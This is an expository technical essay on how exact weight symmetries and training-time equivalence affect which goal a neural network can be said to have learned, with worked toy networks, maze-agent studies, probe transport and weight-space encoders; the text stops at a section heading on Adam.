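# Weight symmetries and training-time agreement as sources of uncertainty about a neural network's learned goal

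## Weights, functions and learned goals

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs score well on a set of examples. When the outputs are actions, such as moves in a maze, people often describe the trained network as having a goal, such as reaching the cheese. But training selects weights by their results on the examples and does not explicitly record a goal. Many settings of the weights give the same results on those examples. Some of these settings compute the same function, while others give different outputs on other inputs. Both facts make it uncertain which goal, if any, a network has learned, though perhaps not to the same degree.

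Most networks work in layers. A *hidden unit*, which sits between input and output, takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and applies a simple rule. The result, which the unit passes on, is its *activation* for that input. A common rule is relu, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The *parameter-function map* takes a setting of the weights to the input-output function that the network computes with them. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) write it as θ ↦ f_θ in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The *training distribution* is the range of inputs that training draws on, together with how often each occurs. An *off-distribution input* is of a kind that training never or almost never included.

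A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, usually based on the state, the action and the state that follows. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward. The designers specify the reward function, which is not part of the network. Once training ends, the agent's actions depend on its weights and inputs, and the training reward has no further effect.

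### Three readings of "goal"

On the *predictive reading*, a network's goal is the reward function that best predicts its choices. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a candidate reward function, they build a family of model agents, one for each level of competence. Each agent earns the reward for its level and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. MEG is how accurately the best of these agents predicts the real system's choices, measured in log probability, minus the accuracy of random guessing.

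Their simplest example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability. The reward is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model agent does the same, and its predictions have an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how well the reward function accounts for the behaviour, whether the mouse seeks the reward or avoids it.

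The reward function that best fits a behaviour need not be the one that produced it. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies (rules for choosing actions) for a small grid, widening the rewarded region from one square to four. As the region grew, the reward function used to compute the policy became a poorer predictor of it, while a narrower function that rewarded only the nearest squares still predicted it well. The policies were optimal by construction, so the mismatch was not due to a failure of learning.

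MEG drew several objections, some from MacDermott and colleagues themselves. It describes behaviour on the distribution where it is measured, so it cannot distinguish a "true" goal from a spurious one that correlates with it there. The score also depends on the choice of variables. If the class of reward functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy is maximally directed at its own actions, so the score is uninformative in that case.

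Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. Some of the problems they raise seem fixable, as they acknowledge. If the maze contains no cheese, or a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, random and optimal behaviour look alike, but MEG already gives zero when the agent cannot affect the outcome. A second mouse is harder to handle, because each animal's best move depends on the other's and the calculation becomes intractable. Their point about granularity matters most for learned goals. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Each description fits the same run through the maze, and only its behaviour in other situations could distinguish them.

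Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal. Success can also mislead about an agent's goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through small grids to a goal square, and in one variant they added a useless key. About 97% of the model's moves were optimal for reaching the square, so that goal predicts its behaviour very well. Yet the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

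On the stricter *robust reading*, a network's goal is the reward function that would still predict its choices in new situations. This reading underlies the idea of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system that did well in training competently pursues the wrong goal off-distribution. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended objective, which is the training reward, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward the agent appears to optimise after the environment has changed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that does not require reinforcement learning or any inner representation of the goal. Under this definition, a goal is consistent with a model's behaviour in some setting if the model does the corresponding task well there, so several goals can be consistent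 with training while the test setting rules some of them out.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that behaviour in training may not be enough to establish the robust reading, even when the observer knows what quantity the agent maximises and the agent has learned exactly what each of its decisions does in the training environment. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two causal models give identical probabilities for every combination of blood pressure and outcome under either treatment. Then the patients start to take a second drug that holds blood pressure at its improved value. The equations now give an average outcome of 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0 under the first model, but 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0 under the second. An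 observer who has only the training behaviour cannot tell which model the agent has learned, or which treatment it will choose.

The agent's reward is the same under both models, and only its beliefs about the world differ. Predicting its behavior in new situations therefore requires knowing both its beliefs and its reward, and a surprising choice is not by itself evidence of a different goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) includes new situations in its definition of an agent, which is a map from every shift in the environment to a policy.

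On the *internal reading*, a goal is a state inside the network that causes its choices. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the classic statement of this reading. It reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. If training produces such a network, the paper calls its internal objective the mesa-objective and distinguishes it from the behavioural objective that an observer would infer. The distinction is needed because a bottle cap, for example, can be described as "optimising" for keeping water in the bottle, though nothing inside it optimises. A trained network may likewise have no mesa-objective. If it has one, its behaviour under changed conditions should follow that objective more reliably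 than it follows the training reward, because the network computes its actions from the mesa-objective.

Evidence for internal goals is mixed. In the grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues also trained *probes*, small classifiers that recover some quantity from a network's activations. The probes recovered a coarse map showing the agent's position and the goal square, and the model's moves broadly fitted that map. This is good evidence that the model represents where the goal square is, but weaker evidence about what goal the model has, since the prompt had named the target.

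Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a second classifier could tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. They attribute the failure to multiple realizability, meaning that very different internals can implement the same goal, though they allow that the classifier may be part of the cause. Using raw weights also makes the problem harder because the numbering of hidden units is arbitrary, so a classifier that reads weights in a fixed order can treat two copies of the same network as different if their units are numbered differently. Rajcic and Søgaard also raise a concern that does not depend on the experiment. A mouse may learn to search for cheese while its internal state registers only "something yellow", in which case part of what makes cheese its goal lies in the maze.

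### Three nested sets of networks

Take one setting of the weights, θ. One can draw three sets around it, each inside the next.

The smallest set is the *orbit* of θ, which contains every weight setting that exact symmetries can reach from θ. An *exact symmetry* (also called gauge freedom) is a change of the weights that leaves the output unchanged on every input. The standard example is swapping two hidden units together with all their connections. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) write the condition for a symmetry g as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x), for all weights θ and all inputs x.

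The *fibre* of a function under the parameter-function map is the set of all settings that compute that function. The fibre that contains θ includes the whole orbit of θ and can be strictly larger. For example, a single unit that computes relu(ax + b) gives zero for every x when a = 0 and b is either 0 or −1, but no renumbering or rescaling turns one of these settings into the other. For some architectures the orbit and the fibre coincide. Zhao and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain conditions, networks with the S-shaped activation rule tanh compute the same function only if they differ by renumberings and sign flips of their hidden units. This comparison counts only the systematic changes that an architecture supplies as symmetries. If arbitrary reshufflings of weight space also counted, the two sets could be made equal by definition.

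The largest set contains all *training-equivalent networks*, those that behave the same as θ on the training distribution, either exactly or within a stated tolerance. Shah and colleagues trace misgeneralization to this set, because two parameter settings can both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. In their account, which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases and on chance, such as the random initial weights.

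This set can be enormous even for a small network. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. It has 128 possible inputs, and so 2^128 possible functions, almost all of which they found the network can express. If training fixed the output on 100 of the 128 inputs, about 2^28 functions (268 million) would still match the training data. These functions are far from equally likely. When the researchers drew weights at random, some functions appeared far more often than others, with frequencies spanning an estimated 39 orders of magnitude, and the frequent ones were simple. A training-equivalent network is therefore a possible outcome of training, but not necessarily a likely one.

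The claim under test is that moving within the orbit preserves the *behavioural content* of a goal, while moving within the training-equivalent set does not. Behavioural content is what the goal implies about the network's choices on all inputs, on and off the training distribution. On the predictive and robust readings, the claim about the orbit follows almost immediately, and extends to the whole fibre, because networks with identical outputs make identical choices everywhere. The internal reading needs more care. A symmetry can move the state that a probe found to another unit or scale. Using the probe on the new copy then requires *transporting* it, which means rewriting it to pick out the same quantity there. Two copies with identical outputs now may also respond differently to more training.

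Training-equivalent networks can differ off-distribution, as the counting above shows. Experiments are needed to determine whether they have different goals or just make different mistakes. These experiments depend on *distinguishing situations*, in which two candidate goals would lead to different actions.

### A running example

Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the problem with an imaginary maze in which all the doors in training are red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, until the agent is put in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment, training an agent in randomly generated mazes to reach a yellow diagonal line, then placing it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, leaving out cases where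 the red line blocked the way to the gem.

A later case study, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), used the same set-up and added a control in which the maze contained a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line, so some contacts with any object are accidental. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses similar mazes, 8 × 8 grids with goal objects in several colours and shapes, and holds out one colour and two shapes for testing.

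A stripped-down version of the maze is small enough to work through by hand. Each object has two features: its yellowness x1 and its line shape x2. The agent scores every object in view and takes the one with the higher score. Two networks can do the scoring:

- Network A computes 0.8 relu(x1) + 0.2 relu(x2).
- Network B computes 0.2 relu(x1) + 0.8 relu(x2).

Both networks have two hidden units, one for each feature, and differ only in the weights from the hidden units to the output. The training data contain only yellow lines, with features (1, 1), and empty squares, with features (0, 0). The designers want the network to fetch lines. "Fetch yellow things" is then a *proxy goal*, one that recommends the same actions as the intended goal in training and different actions in some other situations. Here the two goals recommend different actions when the choice is between a yellow gem, with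 features (1, 0), and a red line, with features (0, 1).

The scores of these two toy networks can be read directly from their formulas, so each interpretation of "goal" can be checked against a known answer. The networks were not trained, and their formulas are not a hypothesis about the maze agents' internals. Real agents learn from pixels and must also find their way through the maze.

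## Weight changes that leave every output the same

Most exact symmetries consist of two changes to the weights, the second of which cancels the effect of the first. Take a network with one hidden layer, which computes

f(x) = W2 σ(W1 x + b).

Consider a network that computes W2 σ(W1 x + b), where x is the input vector, W1 contains the weights into the hidden units, b contains the hidden units' constants, or biases, and W2 contains the weights from the hidden units to the outputs. The activation rule σ acts on each unit separately. If g is an invertible matrix with one row and one column per hidden unit, then replacing W1 with gW1, b with gb and W2 with W2g⁻¹ gives a network that computes W2 g⁻¹ σ(g(W1 x + b)). When σ(gz) = gσ(z) for every vector z, this equals W2 g⁻¹ g σ(W1 x + b), so g⁻¹ and g cancel and the output is unchanged for every x. Zhao and colleagues obtain several of the standard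 symmetries from this one condition. Which matrices satisfy it depends on the activation rule.

### The order, scale and sign of hidden units

A permutation matrix reorders the entries of a vector. If every unit in a hidden layer uses the same activation function, reordering before or after applying it gives the same result, so hidden units can be swapped, along with their weights, without changing the network's output. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) notes that Robert Hecht-Nielsen observed this symmetry in 1990. A layer of 512 hidden units has 512! orderings, a number with 1,167 digits, and in a plain feed-forward network each hidden layer can be reordered independently.

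Relu also allows rescaling. For any c > 0, relu(cz) = c relu(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the output unchanged. This fails for negative c, since relu(−3) is 0 while −relu(3) is −3. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes the same fact in terms of weight sizes: the function depends on the product of the sizes of the incoming and outgoing weights but not on their ratio, though the ratio can affect further training. Tanh allows a sign flip instead. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged.

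Most other matrices fail because applying them before relu gives a different result from applying them after. For example, let g turn a pair of relu units by 90 degrees, sending (z1, z2) to (−z2, z1). Starting from (0, 1), turning first gives (−1, 0), which relu changes to (0, 0). Applying relu first leaves (0, 1), which the turn sends to (−1, 0). In *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in this way why an activation rule that acts on each unit separately restricts feed-forward layers to reorderings. They add that reorderings describe all the freedom in such networks, but relu networks also allow rescaling. Even reordering and rescaling together can miss some relu networks with equal outputs, such as those with duplicated or cancelling units.

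Without an activation rule, every invertible g passes. Such a linear network computes W2W1x, and its output depends only on the product W2W1.

A few symmetries need only one change. Many networks end with softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a policy network's score for "left" is meaningful only relative to its other scores. Batch normalization, which brings each unit's input to mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of data, likewise makes the unit's output independent of the scale of its incoming weights.

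*Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which these results extend from one layer to a deep network. A symmetry of a subnetwork is a symmetry of the whole network if the rest of the network depends on the altered weights only through the subnetwork's output. Moving only some of a unit's connections breaks this condition.

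### Changes of basis inside attention heads

Current language models are mostly transformers, which process text as a sequence of positions, with a vector of d numbers at each. An *attention head* decides how much each position draws on the others. Writing the vector at position m as a row x_m, the head gives position n the score

x_m W^Q (W^K)ᵀ x_nᵀ,

where the matrices W^Q and W^K produce a *query* and a *key*, each D numbers long. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head uses them to average the *values* x_n W^V and writes the result back through (W^O)ᵀ.

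No activation function is applied between W^Q and W^K, so any invertible D × D matrix U gives a symmetry. Replacing W^Q with W^Q Uᵀ and W^K with W^K U⁻¹ leaves their product unchanged, because W^Q Uᵀ (Uᵀ)⁻¹ (W^K)ᵀ = W^Q (W^K)ᵀ. A second invertible matrix can do the same for W^V and W^O. Reordering the heads also leaves the output unchanged, because the layer sums their outputs. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, recall a theorem that these are the only symmetries, provided the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same query–key product. Weights that violate these conditions make up a negligible part of weight space.

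GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, each with dimension D = 64. Each head contributes 2 × 64² = 8,192 free numbers, so the attention layers alone give about 1.2 million independent directions in which the model's 124 million weights can move without changing any output.

| Part of the network | Change to the weights | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
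| Hidden units with a shared rule | Reorder units with all their connections | The collection of units, ignoring order |
| Relu unit | Incoming × c, outgoing ÷ c, with c > 0 | Size of incoming × outgoing weight |
| Tanh unit | Reverse all incoming and outgoing signs | Products of incoming and outgoing weights |
| Linear layers | W1 → gW1, W2 → W2g⁻¹ | W2W1 |
| Query and key | W^Q → W^Q Uᵀ, W^K → W^K U⁻¹ | W^Q (W^K)ᵀ |
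| Value and output | W^V → W^V Vᵀ, W^O → W^O V⁻¹ | W^V (W^O)ᵀ |
| Attention heads | Reorder whole heads | The sum over heads |
| Softmax output | Add one number to all scores | Differences between scores |

### What reduces the freedom in transformers

Three features of transformers shrink these groups. One is the activation function in the feed-forward layers, as described above. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that, in practice, the weights can fully absorb a rotation of a head's values but not one of the feed-forward units.

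Normalization limits which changes of basis in the *residual stream*, the running vector at each position to which every head and feed-forward layer adds its output, leave a transformer's outputs the same. Without normalization, the matrices that read from and write to the stream could compensate for any invertible change of basis. Layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and stretching the vector unevenly before this operation gives a different result from stretching it afterward. According to *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024), the order doesn't matter for rotations that leave the all-ones vector in place, because they preserve both the mean and the length. For a d-dimensional stream, these rotations form the group SO(d − 1). Because every layer adds to the same stream, the same rotation must apply to every layer of an ordinary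 transformer.

The third feature is *rotary position embedding*, which tells the head how far apart two positions are. It splits the query and the key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position, with a different speed for each pair. This puts a rotation R between the two matrices in the score, giving W^Q R (W^K)ᵀ, where R depends on the distance m − n. A change of basis U turns R into Uᵀ R (Uᵀ)⁻¹, so the score stays the same only if Uᵀ R = R Uᵀ at every distance. This rules out any U that mixes pairs rotating at different speeds, and within a pair it allows only a rotation combined with a uniform scaling. Each pair therefore keeps two free numbers, so a head has D free numbers for its queries and keys instead of D². Tran and colleagues show that the value–output freedom remains intact, and that the older sinusoidal encoding, which adds a fixed vector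 to the input at each position, removes no symmetry.

If the two positions are the same, R is the identity and any invertible change of basis is allowed again. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses this to distinguish the product of the query and key matrices at distance zero, which does not depend on the basis, from the family of products at all distances, which has the smaller symmetry group. Many models also share one set of keys among several heads, so those heads must change basis together. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calculates the combined effect of R and shared keys. For 12 heads with D = 64 and 4 groups of keys, its formulas give 256 free numbers for queries and keys, compared with 49,152 without either feature.

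The larger the group of weight changes that preserve every output, the fewer individual parts of a network an interpretability researcher can meaningfully name. A single relu unit is well defined up to its index and scale, but a single coordinate of a query in GPT-2 is not, because a change of basis that leaves every output the same can mix it with the other 63. In a rotary model, the coordinate pairs regain some meaning because each pair rotates at its own speed.

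### Goals defined from outputs

Let Γ be any rule that takes a network's input-output function and returns a goal, or a set of goals that fit equally well. The rule may also use things outside the network, such as the layout of a maze or a list of candidate reward functions. If g is an exact symmetry and θ' = g·θ, then

f_θ' = f_θ, and therefore Γ(f_θ') = Γ(f_θ).

For an agent, the argument needs one more step because an agent's actions affect its later inputs. Suppose both copies start in the same environment under the same conditions. They choose their first action with equal probabilities, so the next state has the same distribution for both, and so does the second action. By the same reasoning at each later step, every possible history is equally likely under either copy. MEG, the predictive measure of MacDermott and colleagues, depends only on the agent's choices in a given environment,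 so it gives both copies the same score for each candidate reward. This is also true in every new environment, so the result holds under the robust reading too.

The proof requires equality on every input. Researchers also use the word "symmetry" for changes that preserve the outputs only on a particular batch of data. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* contains an explicit family of such changes for networks with more hidden units than data points: alter some units freely, then reset the outgoing weights of the others so that the totals on the batch stay the same. The toy networks A and B are related in a similar way. Moving an amount t from A's colour readout to its shape readout gives

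(0.8 − t) relu(x1) + (0.2 + t) relu(x2),

which scores 1 on a yellow line and 0 on an empty square for every t from 0 to 0.6. At t = 0.6, A has become B, and the score of the yellow gem has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2.

Computers also round, so in practice the outputs of two copies agree only up to small numerical errors, which can grow if engineers store the weights at low precision. These errors depend on the basis in which the weights are written, so two copies whose outputs match at full precision can differ slightly after compression. *GaugeQuant* uses this dependence by choosing rotations inside the heads that suppress extreme values before rounding.

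### Transporting probes and directions

On the internal reading, a claim about a goal needs transporting along with the weights. Suppose a symmetry changes the hidden activations from h to gh. A direction v in activation space, such as the change in activations when a cheese appears, then becomes gv. A linear readout r, a row of weights that a probe multiplies with the activations, becomes rg⁻¹. The value that the probe reads is unchanged:

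(rg⁻¹)(gh) = rh.

The rule also covers interventions. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the activations to shift behaviour. Adding v to the original's activations h gives the output W2(h + v), and adding gv to the copy's activations gh gives W2g⁻¹(gh + gv), which is the same. So if adding v makes the original agent go left, adding gv makes the copy go left too.

Directions and readouts transform the same way if g is a rotation or a reordering, because the inverse of such a matrix is its transpose, but they transform differently under rescaling. When a unit's activation becomes five times larger, a direction along that unit also becomes five times larger, while a readout from it becomes five times smaller. Someone who uses a probe's weights as a steering vector is treating a readout as a direction, so the strength of the push depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

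Transport requires knowing g, but if nobody recorded it, one can search for it. To merge separately trained models, Zhang and colleagues look for the reordering that brings the units of two networks as close together as possible, which is a standard assignment problem with an exact solution. They also have a closed formula for the best rotation inside each head. If two networks are exact copies except for such a change, the best match reduces the distance between them to zero. Some distance usually remains between separately trained models, because no exact symmetry connects them.

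### A symmetric copy of network A

Network A, which computes 0.8 relu(x1) + 0.2 relu(x2), has the activations h = (relu(x1), relu(x2)), with colour first and shape second. To make a copy, A′, swap the two units, multiply the shape unit's incoming weight by 5 and divide its readout by 5. The result is

A′(x) = 0.04 relu(5 x2) + 0.8 relu(x1).

The matrix g sends (h1, h2) to (5 h2, h1). For every input, A′ gives the same score as A, including 0.8 for the yellow gem and 0.2 for the red line.

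Two natural descriptions of A are false of A′. The first, "unit 1 detects colour", is false because unit 1 of A′ detects shape. The second is "the most active unit shows the goal". For a slightly bent yellow line with features (1, 0.9), the activations in A are 1 for colour and 0.9 for shape, so the colour unit is the most active. In A′ they are 1 for colour and 4.5 for shape, so the shape unit is the most active. Both networks still score the object at 0.98 and prefer yellow gems to red lines.

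Rescaling a unit by a positive number does not change the size of its readout multiplied by the length of its incoming weight vector. For the colour unit, this product is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 in both networks. For the shape unit, it is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 in A and 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 in A′. The direction of a unit's incoming weights identifies it, and rescaling does not change that direction either. The statement "colour counts four times as much as shape" is therefore true of every network in the orbit of A.

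This recipe needs an adjustment in a deeper network, because rescaling a unit in one layer changes the incoming weights of units in the next, which can change the length of their incoming weight vectors. The product of the weights along a path from an input to an output stays fixed, because rescaling multiplies the weight into the unit by c and divides the weight out of it by c.

Under the transport rule, a colour probe on A with weights (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) on A′, which reads the second unit. A shape probe with weights (0, 1) becomes (0.2, 0), which turns relu(5 x2) back into relu(x2). Without transport, the old shape probe would read colour on A′. The shape direction (0, 1) instead becomes (5, 0). Adding the direction (0, 1) in A or (5, 0) in A′ raises the score by 0.2. Adding the transported probe weights (0.2, 0) in A′ would raise it by only 0.008, which is 25 times less.

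### Renaming units and exchanging concepts

Unlike swapping the names of two hidden units, swapping what they stand for in the world can change a network's outputs. Exchanging colour and shape at the input of A gives 0.8 relu(x2) + 0.2 relu(x1), which is network B. B prefers red lines to yellow gems, so both the function and the goal that best predicts the network's choices have changed.

Renaming units moves their incoming and outgoing weights together, while exchanging concepts moves only one set, here by attaching the strong readout to the shape unit. The exchange doesn't change the training score, because colour and shape always appear together in the training data.

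Exact symmetries therefore keep the input and output coordinates fixed. The software in Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), *Interfaces and Modules*, works out a network's permitted reorderings from its code and applies this restriction automatically, allowing reorderings of hidden coordinates but not external ones. Renumbering the input channels and rewiring the first layer to match would leave the agent's behavior in its maze unchanged, but the network would then be a different function of a differently encoded input.

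### Channels that track the cheese

One search for a goal inside a trained network used a maze agent from Langosco and colleagues. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes. Using three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. This result depends only on the network's outputs, so it holds unchanged for every symmetric copy of the network.

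They then looked about halfway through the network's layers, where the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. They found 11 channels by visual inspection whose positive values followed the cheese. To test whether these channels affect behaviour, they replaced the channels' activations with those recorded in another maze. The most likely action at the agent's decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's position, along with some other information.

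Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5 often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze. But the edited agent sometimes ignored the chosen location, much as the unedited agent sometimes ignores the cheese. Mini and colleagues measured the effect in 13 × 13 mazes without cheese. They averaged, over all target squares, the typical probability per step that the agent would head straight for the target. This average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other routes for cheese information that they had not found.

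Because of the symmetries, "channel 55" and "+5.5" describe this result for only one setting of the weights. In a relu network, a symmetric copy might carry the same signal in channel 7 at twice the size, and the matching edit would be +11 there, provided every layer that writes to or reads from the channel has changed accordingly. In every symmetric copy, some channel follows the cheese, and raising it at a square draws the agent there. Another of their techniques builds steering vectors from the difference between the activations of two runs of the network, for example with and without cheese. Recomputing this difference in a symmetric copy gives gv directly, so the vector doesn't need to be converted separately.

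### Reading goals from raw weights

Rajcic and Søgaard tried and failed to classify networks by task from their raw weights, which raises the question of how much of the failure symmetry can explain. Each task was to separate points from two Gaussian clusters, and the tasks differed in the clusters' means and variances. The classifiers that failed included a non-linear one. The paper describes the networks as "linear feed-forward neural networks", which could mean either of two designs with very different symmetries.

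If the networks had no hidden layer, they had no hidden units to reorder. Each would compute a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, so apart from a possible softmax shift, any change to its weights would change its function. Exact symmetry then could not explain the result. A likelier cause is that many different lines separate two well-spaced clusters, and training can stop at any of them, perhaps close to its random starting point. Some of these lines may also separate the clusters of the other task. The networks would then be training-equivalent, meaning that they compute different functions that fit the same data.

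If the networks had hidden layers without an activation rule, every invertible change of basis in those layers would be a symmetry, which allows far more changes than reordering the units. The smallest such network has one input x, one hidden unit and one output, with weights a and b, and computes abx. Suppose one task requires ab = 1 and the other ab = −1. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) solve the first, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) solve the second. No linear rule on a and b classifies all four correctly, but the product ab does. A non-linear classifier could learn to multiply, so its failure is some evidence against symmetry as the full explanation, though with 1,000 examples or fewer it may not have learned to. Running the classifier on the product of the weight matrices would settle whether symmetry is the full explanation for this design, since the product determines the function.

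Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the weights do not encode goals directly, and that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. The first claim may well be right, but the second does not follow from the experiment, because the weights determine the network's function. One could test each network on new points from both tasks. If it does well on only one, the information about its task is in the weights and the classifier failed to extract it. If it does well on both, there may be no single task for a classifier to find.

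*Weight-space learning* trains networks that take the weights of other networks as input. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes early encoders that read the weights as plain numbers and often failed to generalize to new architectures. Later designs build in the symmetries, so that reordered copies of a network receive the same description. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) notes that most current designs do this for reorderings of hidden units. A third approach feeds test inputs to the network and describes it by its responses. Symmetries don't affect this description, but the description covers only the behaviour that the chosen inputs bring out.

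Kozyra and Bronstein compared several symmetry-aware encoders on a task in which each input network stores a single image, and the encoder must classify the image from the network's weights. On handwritten digits, the 2023 design from *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* reached 85.7% accuracy and their own encoder reached 98.2%. On images of clothing, the figures were 67.1% and 85.3%. A network's weights can thus reveal a good deal about what it computes. The comparison does not show how much the symmetries contributed, since it includes no encoder that ignores them. One competitor that handles scaling as well as reordering did worse than their encoder, which handles only reordering, so covering more symmetries does not guarantee better predictions.

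A harder test used 1,200 image-classifying transformers of 100 designs. The encoder had to predict each one's errors on 20 groups of images, in clean, blurred and noisy versions. On designs absent from training, its ranking of the networks scored 0.80 for agreement with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The best competitor scored 0.55. Much of the gain seems to come from the component that passes information across the whole network. When Kozyra and Bronstein removed it from a smaller version of the encoder, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.33.

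They also found that an earlier encoder omits which head each attention weight belongs to. It treats some reorderings of the weights as symmetries even though they change the transformer's function, so it can give the same description to transformers that act differently. This matters for any search for goals because an encoder that assumes a false symmetry may lose the difference that separates two goals, whereas one that misses a real symmetry has more to learn.

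None of these benchmarks tests whether an encoder can predict a network's goal from its weights. Researchers could test this by training many maze agents, recording whether each goes for the gem or the line in a situation that distinguishes the two goals, and training an encoder to predict the choice from the weights. Comparing a raw-weight classifier with a symmetry-aware one on the same agents would show how much the arbitrary numbering of neurons reduces accuracy. The tools are less ready for current language models. Kozyra and Bronstein's software excludes continuous changes of basis and rejects rotary embeddings, which many of those models use.

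## Further training can separate networks that compute the same function

The proof that symmetric copies have the same goal assumed that their weights stay fixed, but engineers often train a network further. Whether two symmetric copies then continue to compute the same function depends on which symmetry relates them and on the *optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. A gradient lists how fast the loss, the measure of error, changes as each weight increases.

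### Symmetries under plain gradient descent

Write all the weights as one long vector θ, and let the matrix T be the change that a symmetry makes to that vector. T covers both halves of the change, to incoming and outgoing weights alike. Since the two copies compute the same function, L(Tθ) = L(θ) for every θ, and the chain rule gives

∇L(Tθ) = (Tᵀ)⁻¹ ∇L(θ).

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η, so after one step the copy has weights Tθ − η(Tᵀ)⁻¹∇L(θ). To remain a symmetric copy under the same T, it would need weights Tθ − ηT∇L(θ). These weights agree if (Tᵀ)⁻¹ = T, which means T preserves lengths. Reorderings, sign flips and rotations do this, so copies related by them still compute the same function after any number of steps on the same data in the same order. Momentum, which replaces the gradient with a weighted sum of past gradients, does not change this. *An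 Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) applies the result to a rotation of a transformer's residual stream and argues that, since the two networks are in effect the same, any difference in their later training is noise.

Rescaling a pair of matrices changes their sizes, and therefore how fast each one trains. If one matrix grows by a factor of c, its gradient shrinks by the same factor, so it moves c² times less relative to its size, while its partner, which shrinks by c, moves c² times more. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) paused the training of a language model with 123.8 million weights, rescaled pairs of matrices without changing the model's function, and resumed. The loss at restart barely changed, but the final perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, was 3.78 higher than in the control run. Periodically resetting each pair to equal size reduced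 the gap to within 0.02. The same resetting made almost no difference to runs without the deliberate rescaling, so ordinary training may not produce such imbalances.

An imbalance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights can last once it arises. Zhao and colleagues report that in relu networks, the sum of a unit's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays constant when training steps are very small. For the shape unit, this number is 1² − 0.2² = 0.96 in network A and about 25 in its rescaled copy A′. Larger steps can reduce the imbalance.

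### Why Adam depends on the axes

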